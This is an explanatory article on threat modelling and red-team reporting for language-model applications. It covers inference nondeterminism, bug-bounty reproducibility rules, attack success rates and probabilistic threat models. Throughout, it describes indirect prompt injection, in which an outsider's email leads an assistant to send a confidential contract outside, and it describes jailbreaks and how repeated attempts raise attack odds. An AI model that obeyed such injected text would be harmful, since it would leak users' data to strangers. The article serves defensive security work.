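# Threat modelling and red-team reporting for AI applications that fail unpredictably

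## Why the same input can fail differently, and what security testing assumed

Threat modelling and red teaming are methods for finding weaknesses in a computer system before an attacker does. A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, how harm could occur, and what limits the attacker. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a careless user would. Security teams developed these practices for software that fails the same way every time someone triggers the fault. AI applications, which are products built around a language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next), often fail inconsistently. The same request can cause such a product to leak a document on one run and behave correctly on the next. Whoever writes the security report then has to decide how to judge an intermittent failure,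 and published guidance differs on how to do this.

### An email assistant and its parts

A company might give its staff an email assistant that reads an employee's messages, searches the company's files and can send mail in the employee's name. The assistant is built around a language model, but much of the risk comes from the components around the model. The developers write a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions placed before the rest of the model's input, which might describe the assistant's job and forbid it to send payroll files. A search component finds relevant documents and copies passages from them into the model's input, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. A memory keeps notes from earlier sessions. Tools are functions the model can call, such as searching, opening and sending, and permissions determine which mailboxes, folders and recipients those tools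 can reach.

When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software around the model joins the system prompt, the stored notes, the request and the text of the messages into one input. The model may output the summary or a call to a tool, whose result goes back into the input for another round. In the taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), a system that loops this way to carry out a task counts as an *agent*. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a short guide for developers, also maps human approval points. If nothing leaves the company until the employee clicks a button, a wrong output has a smaller *blast radius*, meaning it can do less harm with the data and actions the system can reach.

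### Why two runs differ

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software draws one from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Because each prediction depends on the text before it, one unusual draw can change everything that follows. In the email assistant, a single draw may determine whether the output becomes a summary or a call to the sending tool.

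The same input can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

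The variation comes from rounding. Computers hold these numbers at limited precision, so (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab traced the main effect to the way servers group requests, rather than to parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which engineers often blame. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order in which the processor adds the numbers. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, that can be enough to swap them. The employee's result therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a tester cannot see from outside. After the researchers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed at any batch size, all 1,000 texts matched.

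That repair slows the serving software SGLang by an average of about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A company that runs its own model can choose to accept the slowdown, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to offer the option. The repair also makes outputs repeatable only for inputs that are identical to the last character. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small model gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the exact input was repeated at temperature zero, and in 57% when the input was changed slightly. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

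Much of this variation is harmless. A security team cares far more about whether the assistant mailed out a contract than whether the summary names Queens or New York City. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes the same distinction for business software, where variation matters if two runs differ in a property that the process relies on. Such differences do occur. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a study by Atil and colleagues in which the accuracy of five models on eight tasks varied by up to 15% between runs, at settings that should have been deterministic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests where such shifts arise, reporting that numerical noise hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and has its largest effect between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise should therefore matter most for attacks that leave the model close to an even split between complying and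 refusing.

Other changes come from outside the model. The employee may type the same request on Monday and Tuesday, but by Tuesday new messages have arrived, the file search ranks its results differently, and the memory holds Monday's conversation. The model therefore receives a different input, although the employee can't tell. A tester can freeze the mailbox and files in a test copy, but that copy will differ slightly from the live product.

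Providers also update models without renaming them. In the best-known measurement of this, which is old and concerns arithmetic, Chen and colleagues, whom *PromptResponse* also cites, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Sampling and server load make results vary around a fixed failure rate, but an update can change the rate itself, so a security finding from March may no longer apply to the model customers use in June.

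### The ordinary cycle of test, patch and retest

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes traditional threat modelling as a practice for deterministic software, with known code paths and fairly stable ways of failing. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine sets out the practice as four questions from the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Many teams answer the second question using STRIDE, a checklist of threat types that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999. For the email assistant, a first entry might list the company's contracts as the thing to protect, an outsider who can email staff but cannot log in as the adversary, and an incoming message as the route.

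*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. It divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Management approves the rules and goals during planning. Testers gather information and list possible vulnerabilities during discovery, then try to exploit them in the attack phase to prove that they exist in the real system and show what they expose.

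Red teaming in its older sense is wider and less tied to a list. A team plays a specific adversary with a specific aim, such as reaching the payroll, and often gives the defenders no warning. For AI systems, NIST extends the term to any structured search for flaws, including undesirable behaviour and the risks of misuse. Incident response starts after something has gone wrong. A team works out what happened, contains the damage, removes the cause and restores the service. It should then correct the threat model to include the missed route.

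Suppose that the assistant's file search lacks a permission check, so any employee can open the finance director's folder. The tester records the account, the page and the steps. An engineer follows those steps, sees the same folder, adds the check, and then repeats the steps to confirm that the folder no longer opens. Scarfone and colleagues insist on this last repetition because testers can verify a fix only through "a mirror copy of the original test". Incident responders similarly replay an intruder's steps to find the cause and then to confirm that they have fixed it.

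In security testing, an engineer confirms a report by reproducing the tester's result, then confirms the patch by checking that the result no longer occurs. Both checks depend on the same steps leading to the same outcome. Ordinary software has always had exceptions, such as faults that appear only when two operations coincide, but testers could treat them as unusual cases.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and counting successes

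We can put a different flaw through the same cycle. An outsider sends the employee a message containing text that reads like an order to the assistant. When the employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant sends the outsider a contract. This is *prompt injection*, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Security writers call this form indirect because the attacker never uses the assistant and only leaves text where the assistant will read it.

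*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why developers cannot fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and a database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation. It receives a single stream of text and predicts the next token, and David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection. David C recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code, so that a model that reads mail from strangers does not have access to tools the company would refuse to a stranger.

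The engineer can repair this in two ways. The first is to remove the sending tool, an ordinary software change that one retest can confirm. The second is to train the model to resist the attack, or to mark outside text as data. Either makes the failure rarer but doesn't rule it out, so one retest proves much less.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The attacker is usually an authorised user, such as an employee who coaxes the assistant into drafting a threatening letter. Willison (2024), a software developer, complains that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The two can overlap, since injected text may contain a jailbreak, but a threat model has to distinguish them because the attacker in a prompt injection is a stranger with no account.

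If the tester's message works on the first run and fails on the next three, an engineer who tries it once will probably close the report. Testers therefore have to count how often an attack works, and the usual figure is the *attack success rate*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but published figures for jailbreaks reflect the share of attack goals that testers achieved. A goal is a harmful outcome, such as getting the contract sent outside, and testers may try for it many times. If they make one attempt per goal, the result is a single-attempt rate. If they make several and count the goal as achieved once any attempt succeeds, the result is an at-least-once rate. A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each attempt succeeded.

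The two rates can lie far apart. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 2% and K = 25, all the attempts fail with probability 0.98^25, or about 60%. An outsider who can send 25 emails therefore has roughly a 40% chance of exploiting a weakness that a single test would almost always miss. Likewise, if an engineer's patch changed nothing, one retest will still find no problem 98% of the time, and 25 retests will all find no problem about 60% of the time.

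The formula assumes that p stays the same and that no attempt affects another. A model update halfway through breaks these assumptions, as does memory carried from one attempt to the next. Real attackers also rewrite failed attempts, so a figure based on identical repeats may be too low.

The formula also applies only to a single goal, not to an average over several. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a test of five prompt-injection goals against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every goal had started at 57%, the formula would have given almost 100% after 25 attempts. The actual rate was lower because some goals were much harder than others.

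### Three views of a finding

The older standard for a security test, proving that a vulnerability exists, is easy to meet with AI applications. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. A test using the older standard would therefore report the same finding for all 13, even though contestants found far more successful attacks against some models than others.

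Published practice contains three views of what a finding should be instead. The first is that a finding must be reproducible. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which invites outside researchers to report problems, requires a prompt injection that hijacks an agent to work at least 50% of the time, so the 2% attack on the email assistant would not qualify. The second is that a finding is an estimated failure rate, with a defined target and a known error. Chouldechova and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. The third is that one serious failure is enough. Microsoft holds that high-severity risks need attention however rarely they occur, and that designers should focus on limiting the damage a failure can do.

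One organisation may hold different views of a finding, among those described here, in different documents. Chouldechova and all five co-authors work at Microsoft, whose security guidance puts impact ahead of frequency. They also grant in their paper that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", valuable for the examples it finds, with no attempt at measurement.

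## The view that a finding must be reproducible

Companies ask for repeatable failures most plainly in their *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Suppose a stranger tells the maker of the email assistant that it sent a contract to an outside address. The company's triage staff, who sort incoming reports, have to decide whether this happened and find an engineer to deal with it. Someone also has to decide whether to pay the stranger. These tasks are much easier if a second person can make the assistant send the contract again.

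### Why companies want to see it twice

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes what happens when Google staff cannot reproduce a reported failure. In its first year of paying for bugs in generative AI products, Google received more than 140 reports. About one in six led a product team to change something, which is close to the rate in Google's other bounties. Sometimes staff could not reproduce a failure even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models respond differently to the same request, and a fault may vanish and later come back as Google adjusts a model. Even when nothing has changed, a staff member who sees no failure cannot tell whether they made a mistake, whether the report is wrong, or whether the failure "just happens about once every hundred times". For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that rare, they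 would have to run the input about 300 times, which is a lot of work for a report that may be false.

An engineer checking a repair must do a similar calculation. If the patch did nothing and the original attack worked half the time, five clean retests in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. If the attack worked one time in ten, the engineer would need 33 clean retests for the same assurance. This is probably the best argument for requiring reported attacks to have a high success rate, since a company that cannot tell whether its repair worked has gained little from the report.

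Triage teams also need a quick way to reject invalid reports, and language models have made plausible but false ones easy to write. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated in November 2026, allow the company to suspend people who submit many reports that no human has validated. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that the attack succeeds, and may close theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable". AI products can also mislead the people testing them, because a model can generate text that looks like the output of a program it never ran. A screenshot of a chatbot apparently running an attacker's code may therefore show only made-up output.

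Payment is another reason to require reproducibility. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic generally pay the first person to report a flaw, so they need to know whether two reports describe the same one. Anthropic rewards the first report only if its staff can fully reproduce it. Without that condition, a researcher could submit a vague description early and collect the reward for someone else's careful work.

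### What the companies accept

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026. The 50% reproducibility requirement applies only when an attacker's text "reliably" hijacks another person's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. For other potentially harmful agent actions, OpenAI asks researchers to show "plausible and material harm" and sets no percentage. The program excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine, but OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risks. Researchers can earn up to $7,500 for what SecurityWeek, a trade news site, describes as consistently reproducible issues of high severity.

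OpenAI does not state in the announcement how many attempts the 50% refers to. If the number is small, chance will decide many cases near the threshold. If staff try an attack ten times and its true success rate is 50%, they will see fewer than five successes about 38% of the time. An attack with a true rate of 30% will reach five successes in ten attempts about 15% of the time.

Other companies ask for repeatability without giving a number. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 for flaws in the company's consumer assistant. Google started a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Anthropic runs a public bounty for ordinary security flaws and a separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak.

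| Programme | Wording on repeatability | What counts | What the company leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | "reproducible at least 50% of the time", for agent hijacking | Attacker text that makes a victim's agent act harmfully or leak data, among other abuse risks | General jailbreaks |
| Microsoft, Copilot | "reproducible on the latest, fully patched version of the product or service" | Flaws with a "direct and demonstrable impact on the security of our customers" | Typically, prompt injection that affects only the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, and content issues |
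| Google, AI products | "Reproducibility is key" (Brown and Jaycox, writing before the present programme) | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without approval, among others (SecurityWeek) | Jailbreaks and other content issues |
| Anthropic, public bounty | No reward if a report is "not detailed enough to reproduce the issue" | Vulnerabilities "in our infrastructure and code" | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |
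| Anthropic, model safety | A technique that "reliably elicits policy-violating responses" | Jailbreaks that extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions | Technical flaws, which go to another channel |

Microsoft requires a finding to be reproducible on a particular version of the product. This works for software that a researcher can install, but an online assistant may change overnight, and nobody outside the company can then go back to the earlier model. Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID, which researchers get by typing a command into the chat. Its staff can presumably use the ID to look up what the assistant did, so they may be able to confirm a failure even if they never manage to repeat it.

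Most of these programmes count something as a security issue only if it harms someone other than the person causing it. The outsider's theft of a contract meets that condition, but the employee's threatening letter does not. Brown and Jaycox give this as their first reason for excluding jailbreaks, which usually affect only the user's own session, making their impact hard to assess. They add that staff struggle to decide whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, and that a model may have infinitely many, so fixing them all may be impossible.

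Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a similar distinction. A security vulnerability is a loophole that "requires a fix", while an abuse risk is often inherent to a useful feature, so Google tries to limit exploitation at scale and leaves the feature in place. These rules once covered AI issues, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that Google had moved those to a separate programme. When it launched that programme, Google told researchers that a bounty was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked them to report those issues inside the product.

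*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere. An injection that steals data can therefore qualify for a bounty, so SecurityWeek is too broad in listing prompt injection among Google's exclusions. It is less clear whether Anthropic's public bounty covers prompt injection, because its rules exclude problems with "model content and responses" and do not mention prompt injection by name.

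Companies that pay for jailbreaks usually use "repeatable" to mean that an attack works on many different requests, whereas the 50% rule tests how often the same attack works. Anthropic wants a *universal* jailbreak, one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported the same condition, with Anthropic accepting only repeatable flaws that could consistently produce a variety of bad outputs. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), one prompt had to get answers to all ten questions in a set on biological and chemical risks, so a jailbreak that worked every time on only one question would have failed.

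### Attacks below the threshold

A 50% threshold doesn't account for repeated attempts. An attack that works 10% of the time falls below the threshold, yet it has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. An attack that just meets the threshold has about the same chance after four. The outsider who wants a contract from the email assistant therefore has to send 25 messages instead of four, which gives the company more chances to notice but takes the attacker almost no extra effort.

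tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a personal blog post, makes this objection with an attack that works 8% of the time. Its example exaggerates. The writer imagines an agent that makes a million tool calls a day and arrives at 80,000 unauthorised money transfers, which would be right only if every call carried the attack. An attacker who gets 1,000 malicious messages in front of the agent should expect about 80 successes. That is still plenty, and the writer's conclusion holds: a bounty that applies a 50% rule to AI products will turn away failures that matter.

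OpenAI does not explain the 50% figure or address this objection in its announcement. The blogger says that many conventional bounties already require 50%, but doesn't name any. If so, OpenAI may have kept a familiar rule. In a post on its Atlas browser, OpenAI calls prompt injection an "open challenge" and hopes to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". By that standard, reducing an attack's success rate from 50% to 10% is progress, and a company with limited staff might sensibly begin with the attacks that work most often. This doesn't explain why an attack on someone's payroll files that works 10% of the time should earn no reward.

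The reproducibility rule also applies only to payment, so OpenAI can fix a flaw without paying for the report. It considers some reports of flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Agent hijacking is a listed category, so a researcher whose hijacking attack works 10% of the time has no clear route to a reward.

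Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic addresses the objection in its rules. Since they set no percentage, an attack that works 10% of the time could qualify with either company if it meets the other conditions and staff try it enough times to see it work. A staff member who tries such an attack once will miss it 90% of the time, and one who tries five times will still miss it 59% of the time. Neither company states how many times its staff will try. If they try only once, they will also miss half of the attacks that work 50% of the time, so their practice could be stricter for researchers than OpenAI's written rule. Brown and Jaycox, writing for Google, come closest to answering the objection. They concede that their staff can't reproduce rare failures, and plan to look for safe ways to collect the technical details needed to do so.

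A threshold also changes what researchers do before they report a flaw. A researcher whose attack works 10% of the time has a reason to keep improving it until it works half the time. Engineers then get a clearer example, but the company learns about the weakness later, and the researcher has built a better attack. Microsoft's general terms partly avoid this by letting researchers report a flaw without a working exploit. They may receive part of the reward then, and more if they supply the exploit within 90 days. Under the company's standard awards, a complete report of a critical flaw earns $5,000 and an incomplete one earns $500, though the incomplete report is not necessarily handled later.

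### When a researcher may publish

In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher tells the company about a flaw privately and publishes after the company has had time to fix it. Under Google's usual policy, which Brown and Jaycox apply to AI flaws, researchers must give reasonable notice to qualify for a reward, but Google does not try to control what they publish afterwards. "We buy bugs, not silence", they write. Microsoft requires researchers to withhold detailed attack code until 30 days after the fix, and a researcher who sets Microsoft a deadline loses the reward. Anthropic asks researchers in its public bounty to wait for written confirmation before publishing. Its model safety programme is much stricter and has a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks already resolved.

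These arrangements depend on everyone being able to tell when a flaw is gone. Suppose Microsoft trains its assistant to resist an attack, and the success rate drops from 10% to 1%. The terms don't define a fix precisely enough to settle whether the 30 days have begun. The researcher can't easily test whether the flaw is gone, since 25 attempts in a row would probably all fail at a success rate of 1%.

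A conventional security notice names the repaired version and often carries a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. The tianpan.co post recommends that a notice about an AI flaw state how often the attack still succeeds after the repair and warn that the same class of attack may return in a later model. According to the post, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid for reports of flaws in AI agents in 2025 and filed no CVE for several of them. Customers who rely on the catalogue would have missed those flaws.

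Low success rates also weaken a researcher's incentive to wait before publishing an attack. The reward is Google's main means of persuading researchers to wait, and a researcher whose attack works too rarely to qualify loses no reward by posting it. Companies would benefit from knowing early that a researcher plans to publish. Yet of the 12 reporting forms and schemes that Longpre and colleagues compared, only two include a question about whether the reporter has gone public or is about to. One is Google's, and the other is from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure between researchers and companies.

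### What a flaw report should contain

If every company asks for different evidence, researchers have to write the same report several times. Anthropic (2026) told researchers, in a disclosure policy it has since closed, to report a flaw separately to each company whose service it affected. A standard report would avoid this repetition. Longpre and co-authors called for better flaw reporting in 2025. Longpre and colleagues built on that work with FLARE-AI, an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. They define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

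The reporting forms the researchers surveyed vary widely in length. MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has a form with 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form has seven. To identify the model, most forms ask only for its name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the reporter's location and how the reporter accessed the model, since the same model may be available through a website, a programming interface and another firm's product. In consultations with 49 experts, people who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive reports wanted more detail.

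FLARE-AI therefore requires six pieces of information: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the categories of impact, and the time. The optional fields are

- session identifiers, so that the company can find its logs;
- steps to reproduce the flaw;
- "statistical validation metrics";
- the groups of people affected;
- geographic context;
- any policy the behaviour violates;
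- evidence files with descriptions;
- whether the flaw is already public.

Steps to reproduce are optional on this form, although every bounty in the table treats repeatability as important. This makes sense because the form also accepts reports of harm that has already occurred, which nobody should have to cause again. The statistical field is less satisfactory because Longpre and colleagues do not explain what belongs in it, and their sample report gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon" without a count of attempts. An engineer cannot tell from that word whether the failure rate is 10% or 1%, and so cannot work out how many retests a repair would need.

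The tianpan.co post lists more specific requirements: the exact input, the model version, the settings and tools in use, the number of successes in at least 20 attempts, and a log of at least one complete success. A researcher might then report 12 successes in 50 attempts, and the company's staff could run their own 50 and compare. A second person can still check the finding, but does so by repeating the measurement. Longpre and colleagues describe a similar approach at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference. Participants received a description of a model's purpose and scope, prepared statistically valid reports of its flaws, and took disputes to an independent panel.

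## The view that a finding is an estimated failure rate

A researcher who reports 12 successes in 50 attempts has described only those 50 attempts, but the company wants to know how often the attack will work on its customers. In a position paper about this gap, Chouldechova and colleagues accept that failure rates can support conclusions about safety, provided testers first say exactly what a rate is meant to estimate. They find that published work on jailbreaks often leaves this out.

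### From the patients to the population

The argument starts with an imaginary medical trial. Doctors randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one. After three years, 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are still alive. Those percentages are facts about the patients in the trial. If the doctors then call the new treatment superior, they are also inferring that survival would differ among the wider population of patients, and judging that three-year survival is a good measure of a treatment, although patients also care about side effects and cost.

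Statisticians call the 65% an *estimate*. The *estimand* is the quantity the doctors want to know, survival across the whole population under the new treatment, which nobody can observe directly. In red teaming, the same percentages might describe two jailbreak methods, one that succeeded on 65% of goals and another on 40%. Anyone who calls the first method better is comparing two estimands, and the percentages are only evidence about them.

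A published estimate can leave unclear what is being estimated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model several generations old. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and reported that four, or about 1.2%, produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But its testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. The share of responses that were harmful could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Customers would care about this share because they receive responses one at a time.

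### A threat model with probabilities

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to write down a *probabilistic threat model*, M = (s, D, C), before they calculate anything. The success criteria, s, are a rule that takes an attack goal P and the system's response R and returns 1 if the response is a real failure and 0 if it isn't. The ideal rule would match the rulings of an expert who applies the company's policy perfectly, so testers use a judge, J, that approximates it. D is a probability distribution over goals that specifies how often each harmful outcome comes up. Testers use their list of goals in its place. C covers the conditions, such as what attackers know, what resources they have, and whether they developed their attacks on this system or a different one.

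With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

α = Pr [ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D,

where L is the system under test and τ(P) is the attack built for goal P. In words, α is the chance that a single attempt succeeds when someone picks the goal at random from D and attacks under conditions C. The authors call it the attack success probability.

The definition was written for jailbreaks, but it needs little change for the email assistant. The assistant's developers might set s to 1 whenever it sends text from a confidential file to an outside address. They would have to decide whether a draft that waits for the employee's approval also counts. For C, they might specify an outsider who can send one email, knows the product but not its system prompt, and never sees the assistant's output. They would also fix the model version, the contents of the mailbox and the employee's request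 for a summary.

D is harder to choose. Suppose that 60% of attackers want contracts, 30% want payroll files and 10% want board minutes, and that single attempts at these succeed 2%, 10% and 30% of the time. Then

α = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 7.2%.

A tester who gave the three goals equal weight would get 14%. The assistant behaves the same way in both calculations, so a reader who doesn't know the weights could mistake the difference for a decline in security.

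The success criteria can matter even more. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. The organisers fixed the simulated employee's requests. Contestants knew how each defence worked and learned which stages each message had passed, but they could not see the system prompt, the name of the sending tool or the model's output. To succeed, a message had to reach the model, escape the defences and make the assistant send a particular email. Contestants wrote about 208,000 distinct messages. Around 29,000, or 14%, triggered the sending tool, but only about 3,000, or 1.4%, did so without being detected. Counting every message that triggered the tool as a success would therefore give a rate ten times as high as counting only those that also escaped detection. Neither percentage estimates the risk to a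 real company, because the contestants were experimenting, with prizes on offer and no penalty for failure.

### Two conditions for comparing rates

Companies usually want a failure rate so they can compare it with the rate before a patch or the rate for a competing product. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful.

*Conceptual coherence* requires the estimands to be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would not meet this requirement. Jailbreak researchers have made comparisons of this kind, in one case between a method with 392 attempts at each goal and a rival with one. Comparisons between types of harm have a similar problem. If an assistant leaks board minutes more often than contracts, the testers may have written tests for the minutes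 that were more likely to cause a leak. Under this criterion, the comparison would be acceptable if both sets of tests matched what people try on the live product.

Sometimes two different failure rates are both reasonable to estimate, and people confuse them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated attack that searches for better wordings succeeded 5.02% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.75% against its successor, Fable 5.1. But Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1. After the researchers adjusted for this, the rates were 9.7% and 12.1%, so much of the older model's apparent advantage came from declining to answer. The first pair of rates suits a company that wants to know how often attackers succeed, while the second is better for judging how safely a model handles the requests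 it answers.

*Measurement validity* requires a test to measure the estimand it claims to. A poor list of requests can prevent this. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a widely cited jailbreak study. Models in that study had complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests when given them exactly as written. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy at the time, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers harmless questions will look unsafe on such a list. A judge that makes different mistakes on different systems can also make one of two equally safe products look safer than the other.

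The test environment can also be unrepresentative. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) covers 37 real applications and more than 143,000 queries, and reports that real applications are more vulnerable to prompt injection than the test applications researchers usually use. A rate measured in a laboratory copy of the email assistant might therefore be too low for the product customers use.

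Running an identical test twice does not guarantee that the second result is valid. If the developers train the assistant on the messages from the last engagement, it may resist those messages and still fail on new ones. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models, have the same problem when their questions end up in a model's training data. Tests can also differ and both be valid. A company measuring toxic speech in Canada would need different procedures for English and French, with one shared definition of what counts as toxic.

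Confidence intervals don't satisfy either condition. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to steal a contract and succeed 200 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%, which reflects how much the result would vary by chance if they repeated the test. If their judge counted unsent drafts as leaks, more attempts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. More attempts also wouldn't make this rate comparable with another company's at-least-once rate, because the two rates measure different things.

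For anyone who wants to compare attack success rates, the authors make four recommendations:

1. Define what the test measures, for example with a probabilistic threat model.
2. Choose estimands that can be compared and that would support the intended conclusion.
3. Check that complying with each request on the list would meet the success criteria.
4. Report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method where relevant, and correct the rates if its errors differ significantly.

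The group's position has softened. An earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), concluded that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The newer paper explains what would make a comparison valid, which is more useful to a company that has to decide whether a patch worked. Its requirements are still hard to meet. It found that researchers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, and that these problems usually cannot be fixed afterwards without very detailed logs.

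### What NIST's guidance adds

NIST's statistical guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the questions that might have been included. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they would differ on similar questions. In the same way, a patch to the email assistant might clearly reduce leaks on the 20 goals that the testers tried without giving the company much reason to expect the same on other goals.

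Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This technique can give narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied less between questions.

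Intermittent failures with the same average rate can pose different risks. Suppose two email assistants each leak data in 10% of attempts. The first leaks every time on one goal in ten and never on the others, while the second leaks 10% of the time on every goal. With 25 independent attempts at each goal, an attacker would achieve only 10% of the goals against the first assistant, but about 93% against the second. Engineers fixing the first assistant can look for what is special about the goals that trigger leaks, whereas the second has a general weakness.

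There is little official guidance on red teaming itself. The draft that NIST introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write about other kinds of evaluation later. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. A draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) has opened for comment until December 18 is closer to what testers need. It classifies attacks on AI agents partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which gives testers a shared vocabulary for writing down C. Testers still have to choose D and decide how to sample from it.

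### Attackers who adapt

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because an attacker whose first email achieves nothing can write a better one, while patients in a trial do not look for ways to make the treatment fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes this objection to tests that use a fixed set of attacks, which can make a weak defence look strong. In its experiments, attacks tailored to each of 12 well-known defences broke them fully or substantially.

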